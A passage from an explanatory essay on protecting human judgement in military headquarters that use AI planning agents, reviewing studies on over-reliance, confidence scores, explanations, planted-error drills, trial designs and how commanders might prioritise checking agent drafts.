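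Letting commanders decide how much authority an agent holds works only if they actually decide. Army Cyber Command has a board that makes this decision for each task. In a headquarters without such a board, an agent's authority may be whatever access its builder happened to grant, and the commander may not learn that it could reroute her fuel until her tanks run out.

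## Which designs, drills and tests protect human judgement?

Limits on an agent's authority do little to protect judgement if an officer approves whatever the agent drafts. A headquarters can also change how the agent presents its work, train the officers who review that work, and test officers and agents together. None of the experiments behind the remedies in the table took place in a working military staff.

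| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Accepting wrong advice | Experiments with civilians |
| Showing uncertainty | Trusting every answer equally | Experiments with conflicting results |
| Showing sources | Accepting wrong advice | Experiment with civilians |
| Giving explanations | Rejecting right advice | Experiments; can increase trust in wrong advice |
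| An agent that argues against the plan | Agreeing too early | Experiments with small civilian groups |
| Learning how the agent works | Misjudging its strengths | One small experiment |
| Planting errors | Fading vigilance | Indirect evidence |
| Planning without agents | Deskilling | Professional advice |
| Named validators | Drafts nobody has checked | Professional advice, some indirect evidence |

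### Designs

Suppose an agent estimates that a march will take four hours. An officer who has already written down an estimate of five hours has a reason to check the road, but one who hasn't made an estimate may accept the agent's.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for it. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice three times in four.

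| Result | No AI | AI advice with an explanation | AI advice with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking helped people resist wrong advice, though they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It barely changed the overall score, apparently because people also rejected some good advice. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, people with forced thinking chose correctly about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for other AI users.

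At those rates, forced thinking would lower the overall score by about 4 points if the AI were right 95 times in 100. It therefore suits decisions where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction. Participants also found these designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Officers' preferences might therefore be a poor basis for choosing an army's software.

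Committing to an answer in writing may also lead an officer to defend a bad figure. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

A written first judgement also leaves a record. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard three-stage method in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then decide. Comparing the prediction with the decision shows how far each person relied on the AI. Writing a whole order first would lose the time the agent saves, but each officer on a staff could note the longest march time and the three worst risks. An officer who has listed a risk is also more likely to notice when the agent's brief leaves it out.

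An agent could instead mark its doubtful answers, so that officers know which ones to check. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model's estimates about housing, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several in which statements of uncertainty reduced over-reliance.

Confidence scores can also make people's judgements less accurate when the AI is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a wrong AI verdict with a confidence score had about 30 percent lower odds of labelling an item correctly than raters without help. The odds were more than 50 percent lower for raters who saw the AI's evidence and reasoning instead of the score. They were also lower for raters who saw only the verdict, but that difference was not statistically significant.

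A confidence score is useful only if it is lower when the agent is wrong. An army can test this before it buys the software by checking whether about 90 in every 100 answers marked "90 percent" are right.

Explanations have a similar weakness, since a good explanation of a wrong answer is persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions that few people could answer unaided. An AI answered half of them wrongly, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources or both. The last column, which isn't in the paper, applies the same rates to an AI that is right nine times in ten.

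| Added to the AI's answer | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with a 90% reliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This raises average accuracy if the AI is usually right, but people also accept more of its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias.

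Sources made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Opening a source raised the time per question from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37 percent of answers right, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

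Checking 200 statements in an order would take over three hours at a minute each. Links to the exact source paragraph would help, as would explanations whose mistakes are easy to spot. In the same experiment, people followed 83 percent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but only 70 percent when it contradicted itself. Requiring an agent to list the distance and speed behind each march time, rather than describe the road in a fluent paragraph, gives an officer something to recalculate.

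### An agent that argues against the plan

A commander can ask someone to argue against a plan before she approves it, but people argue weakly for views they don't hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests that AI may argue the opposing case better. It cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate made groups examine their information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions. This appears to be the experiment in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

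Rank may weaken this effect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group spent 20 minutes in an online chat choosing whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions gave the junior a different preference from the seniors. In some discussions, an AI challenged the majority with a question after every eight messages.

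Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when the AI did this, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. But the seniors' preference still won about 80 percent of the time across the experiment, and some of them took no notice of the software. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the challenges improved any decision.

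In another version, the junior could send an objection privately to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. This was meant to protect juniors, but their sense of safety fell by 1.4 points, and several felt dismissed when the others ignored the message. A captain who doubts the fuel plan would probably do no better by sending her objection through an agent. The commander also wouldn't learn that it came from someone who has run convoys, so asking her directly seems wiser.

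Arguing also takes effort. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, one junior participant thought it was better to decide without AI if the outcome would be the same.

### Drills

Officers can learn how an agent behaves before they rely on it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared two ways of teaching this. Sixty people from a university each flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside another flown by a rule-based program, which was much simpler than today's agents. Each person and the program worked together to identify targets and then the targets' weapons, which meant flying within range of those weapons.

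Twenty participants read a six-page model card, a document describing the program's design, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 practised with the program for one round, and the rest did neither. All then played four rounds of four minutes each.

| Preparation | Average score | Typical spread of scores | Quiz on the program (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
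| Neither | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but both prepared groups more often sent the program's sturdier aircraft to identify weapons. The unprepared group moved towards this tactic in later rounds, so preparation mainly saved time.

Those who read the card tended to leave the program to deal with all the danger. That earned a safe score of about 1,300 (600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft), but it ruled out the bonus for finishing early, because the program couldn't identify every weapon alone. People who had practised were more willing to let the program set its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration.

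Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and free experimentation, but they didn't test the combination. In interviews, participants valued knowing how the program chose targets and what it did better than they could, so the document should probably cover both. Most found the program's formulas too complicated to use. Eight of the 20 readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read, which is a reason to issue the document before an exercise rather than during a crisis.

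Training can also focus on an agent's known failures. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a naval mine-detection task in which people first saw examples of the software's correct detections, misses and false alarms. A planning staff could similarly study examples such as a brief that omits a risk and a timetable that includes an impossible march. The evidence for general teaching about AI is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they also get such training, but in the trial that Sánchez describes, wrong advice still misled trained physicians. Lessons about an agent's failures need updating whenever its model changes.

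Planted errors are deliberate mistakes that an instructor puts into an agent's drafts to keep reviewers alert. In the earlier example, bored reviewers let through 2.4 of the 3 errors that an agent made in 100 drafts. If seven planted errors restored the catch rate to 80 percent, 0.6 of the real errors would get through. The instructor would need a list of the planted errors so that any the reviewers missed could be removed before the order went out.

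Planting errors in a machine's drafts could plausibly make officers more vigilant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often. But they still caught fewer than people who did the task by hand, so planted errors probably can't restore full vigilance. Planted errors may also make officers suspicious of good drafts, so instructors should count needless corrections as well as missed errors.

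Planted errors can also measure how far people over-rely on AI. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 percent, and that of inexperienced readers from 80 to 20 percent. The study shows how large the problem can be, but it does not show that training with planted errors would fix it.

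Planted errors should resemble the agent's own. The ship-manoeuvring experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* used software that failed more often on harder problems, because real software probably does too. For a military staff, many of the planted errors should be omissions, because models writing mission analysis briefs mostly err by leaving things out.

Support for planning without agents comes from professional experience. Writing for the Modern War Institute, the captains of the 101st advise staffs to assume that their network will fail, find out which tools would still work, and rehearse without the others. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 thesis by Michael Brode, who wants operators to train both with and without automation so that they know when to override it. Another thesis, by Major Justin Gates, recommends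 more manual flying practice. He cites the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots were ill prepared to fly by hand.

None of this advice establishes how much practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists went on doing many examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If the software caused the fall, that practice didn't prevent it. Practice also takes a lot of time. Mission analysis by hand took about 70 person-hours at the Staff College, so doing it once a quarter would take about 280 person-hours a year.

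The captains also draw on experience when they argue for named validators, each responsible for one type of product. They want a single authoritative copy of every document and a record of its versions. They write that without these measures a brigade with AI is worse off than one without it, which is a strong claim to make from a rotation with no comparison group.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases in which one party hasn't responded, offers indirect support. People reviewed the cases one legal requirement at a time with an AI's recommendations. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either unaided people or the AI alone. This supports using a checklist more than it supports naming a validator. A validator may sign a 50-page order out of habit, but having to confirm the march times and phase lines separately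 makes her look at them. She also needs enough time to check them, or she will be blamed for mistakes she didn't have time to catch.

### Why the software's own score is not enough

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians who had a language model and 74 percent for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided physicians. A hospital that had tested only the model would have expected a much larger improvement than the physicians showed.

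A National Academies committee made the same point about teams in general. It judged that a team of people and AI will outperform either alone only if the people can predict what the AI will do, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input and control it in time. A benchmark score for the software doesn't measure these abilities.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, wants armies to change the standard they use to judge AI. He argues that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that identifies vehicles, because somebody can check the answer. It works less well for plans and predictions of what an enemy will do, because a plan that failed may have been the best one available, and one that worked may have rested on a false pattern in the data.

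Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries do not. He concludes that armies should judge whether the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures fits the situation it works in. He divides fit into three parts:

- **Representation.** Does the staff get the relevant information in a form it can understand, without too much effort?
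- **Inference.** Do the people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation and help the commander act?
- **Adaptation.** Do those explanations lead to timely decisions, and does the staff change its view when events contradict it?

A staff would ask these questions again in every planning cycle, because an arrangement that fits one week may not fit the next.

Pfaff argues this but does not test it, and he offers no scale that would let two observers agree on how well a system fits. Plans also contain many puzzles, such as how long a column takes to cross a river, and reliability matters for all of them. Even predictions can be checked in bulk. If an agent gives each of 100 enemy moves in exercises a 70 percent chance, about 70 should happen. But his point about adaptation is valuable because ordinary accuracy scores leave it out. A trial could measure adaptation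 by changing the enemy's position halfway through and timing how long the staff takes to revise its plan.

### A trial with four arms

A trial of a planning agent would need four arms to show whether officers and agents plan better together and whether the officers would notice if the agent went wrong.

| Arm | What to measure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | Quality of the plan, time, serious errors | H, the score without an agent |
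| Agents alone | The same, over several runs | A, and how much it varies |
| Mixed team | The same, plus every change officers make to the agent's work | Whether T is greater than both H and A |
| Mixed team with planted errors | Share of errors caught, right answers rejected, time to notice | Whether officers still exercise judgement |

The organisers would randomly assign staffs to the three arms that include officers, and give every arm the same problems, documents and deadline. Judges would score the plans blind. The organisers should warn all the mixed teams that drafts may contain errors, because a warning to only one arm would make that arm more careful.

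In both mixed arms, the organisers should count how often officers follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override right advice and override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records the same four outcomes. Planted errors make the count easier because the organisers know how many there are, but these errors should go in a separate arm so that they don't lower T.

Such a trial needs many staffs. Suppose an army wants to know whether a new screen raises the share of planted errors that officers catch from 50 to 70 percent. A standard calculation shows that it would need about 93 planted errors for each version of the screen to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Twelve staffs with eight errors each would supply 96 for one version, but errors given to the same staff aren't independent tests, because a careless staff may miss all eight. The army would therefore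 need more than twelve staffs per version.

A short trial would also miss changes in how officers use the agent. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such software dealt with the effects of repeated use. They split the total effect into two parts:

total effect = effect on first use + effect of habituation

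Suppose that after three months, staffs using an agent for the first time score 10 points above staffs without one, while staffs that have used it all along score only 4 points above. Habituation has reduced the agent's benefit by 6 points, and the army should find out why before it buys more licences. To measure this effect, Wang and Baiocchi would give some people the software throughout, give others none, and have the rest start or stop at different times. Their method assumes a fixed algorithm, so a model update during the trial would make the results hard to interpret.

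They also define a "skilling effect", which is the difference between people who have been using the software and people who never had it, once neither group has it. A follow-up to the four-arm trial could measure this. The army would test how well each staff plans by hand, randomly assign staffs to plan with or without agents for six months, and then test them all by hand again on new problems of equal difficulty.

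The comparison group matters because officers normally improve with experience. If the staffs with agents fall from 70 to 66 points and the others rise from 70 to 74, the skilling effect is −8 points, twice the fall in the first group's own scores. A further test after two weeks of planning by hand would show whether the loss lasts. The hardest part might be keeping the comparison group from using agents for six months, because anyone in the US forces can open GenAI.mil.

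### Where to spend the time

Nearly every remedy slows the staff down, and armies buy agents largely for speed. Under the one-third rule, a headquarters uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. The 101st brigade took 23 hours to produce its orders, so it already needed 69 hours' notice. Two more hours of checking would raise that to 75 hours. Without the extra notice, the checks would cut into the battalions' time.

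A commander can't afford to check everything equally, so she should spend the time where it prevents the most harm. For each product, that is roughly

chance of a serious error × chance that the check finds it × harm ÷ minutes needed

The figures below are invented, with harm in points that the commander assigns.

| Product | Chance of error | Chance the check finds it | Harm | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
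|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase lines and boundaries | 5% | 90% | 200 | 15 | 0.60 |
| March times | 10% | 80% | 100 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Summary of drone reports | 20% | 30% | 50 | 40 | 0.08 |
| Format of an annex | 30% | 95% | 1 | 10 | 0.03 |

With 35 minutes to spare, this commander should have her staff check the phase lines and march times and let the annex go out badly formatted. Planting errors can show how often checks catch them. She has to estimate the harm an error would do herself, and that depends partly on whether she can undo it. An artillery strike on friendly troops can't be undone, but a warning order can go out early because a later order can correct it.

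The officer who checks the phase lines should be fresh and have nothing else to do for those 15 minutes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

The drone summary is the second most likely product to mislead the commander, after the badly formatted annex. But a 40-minute check would find only three in ten of its errors, because the officer can't read 25,000 reports. More checking would help little, so the commander would do better to send a scout to look at the ground that matters most to her plan.
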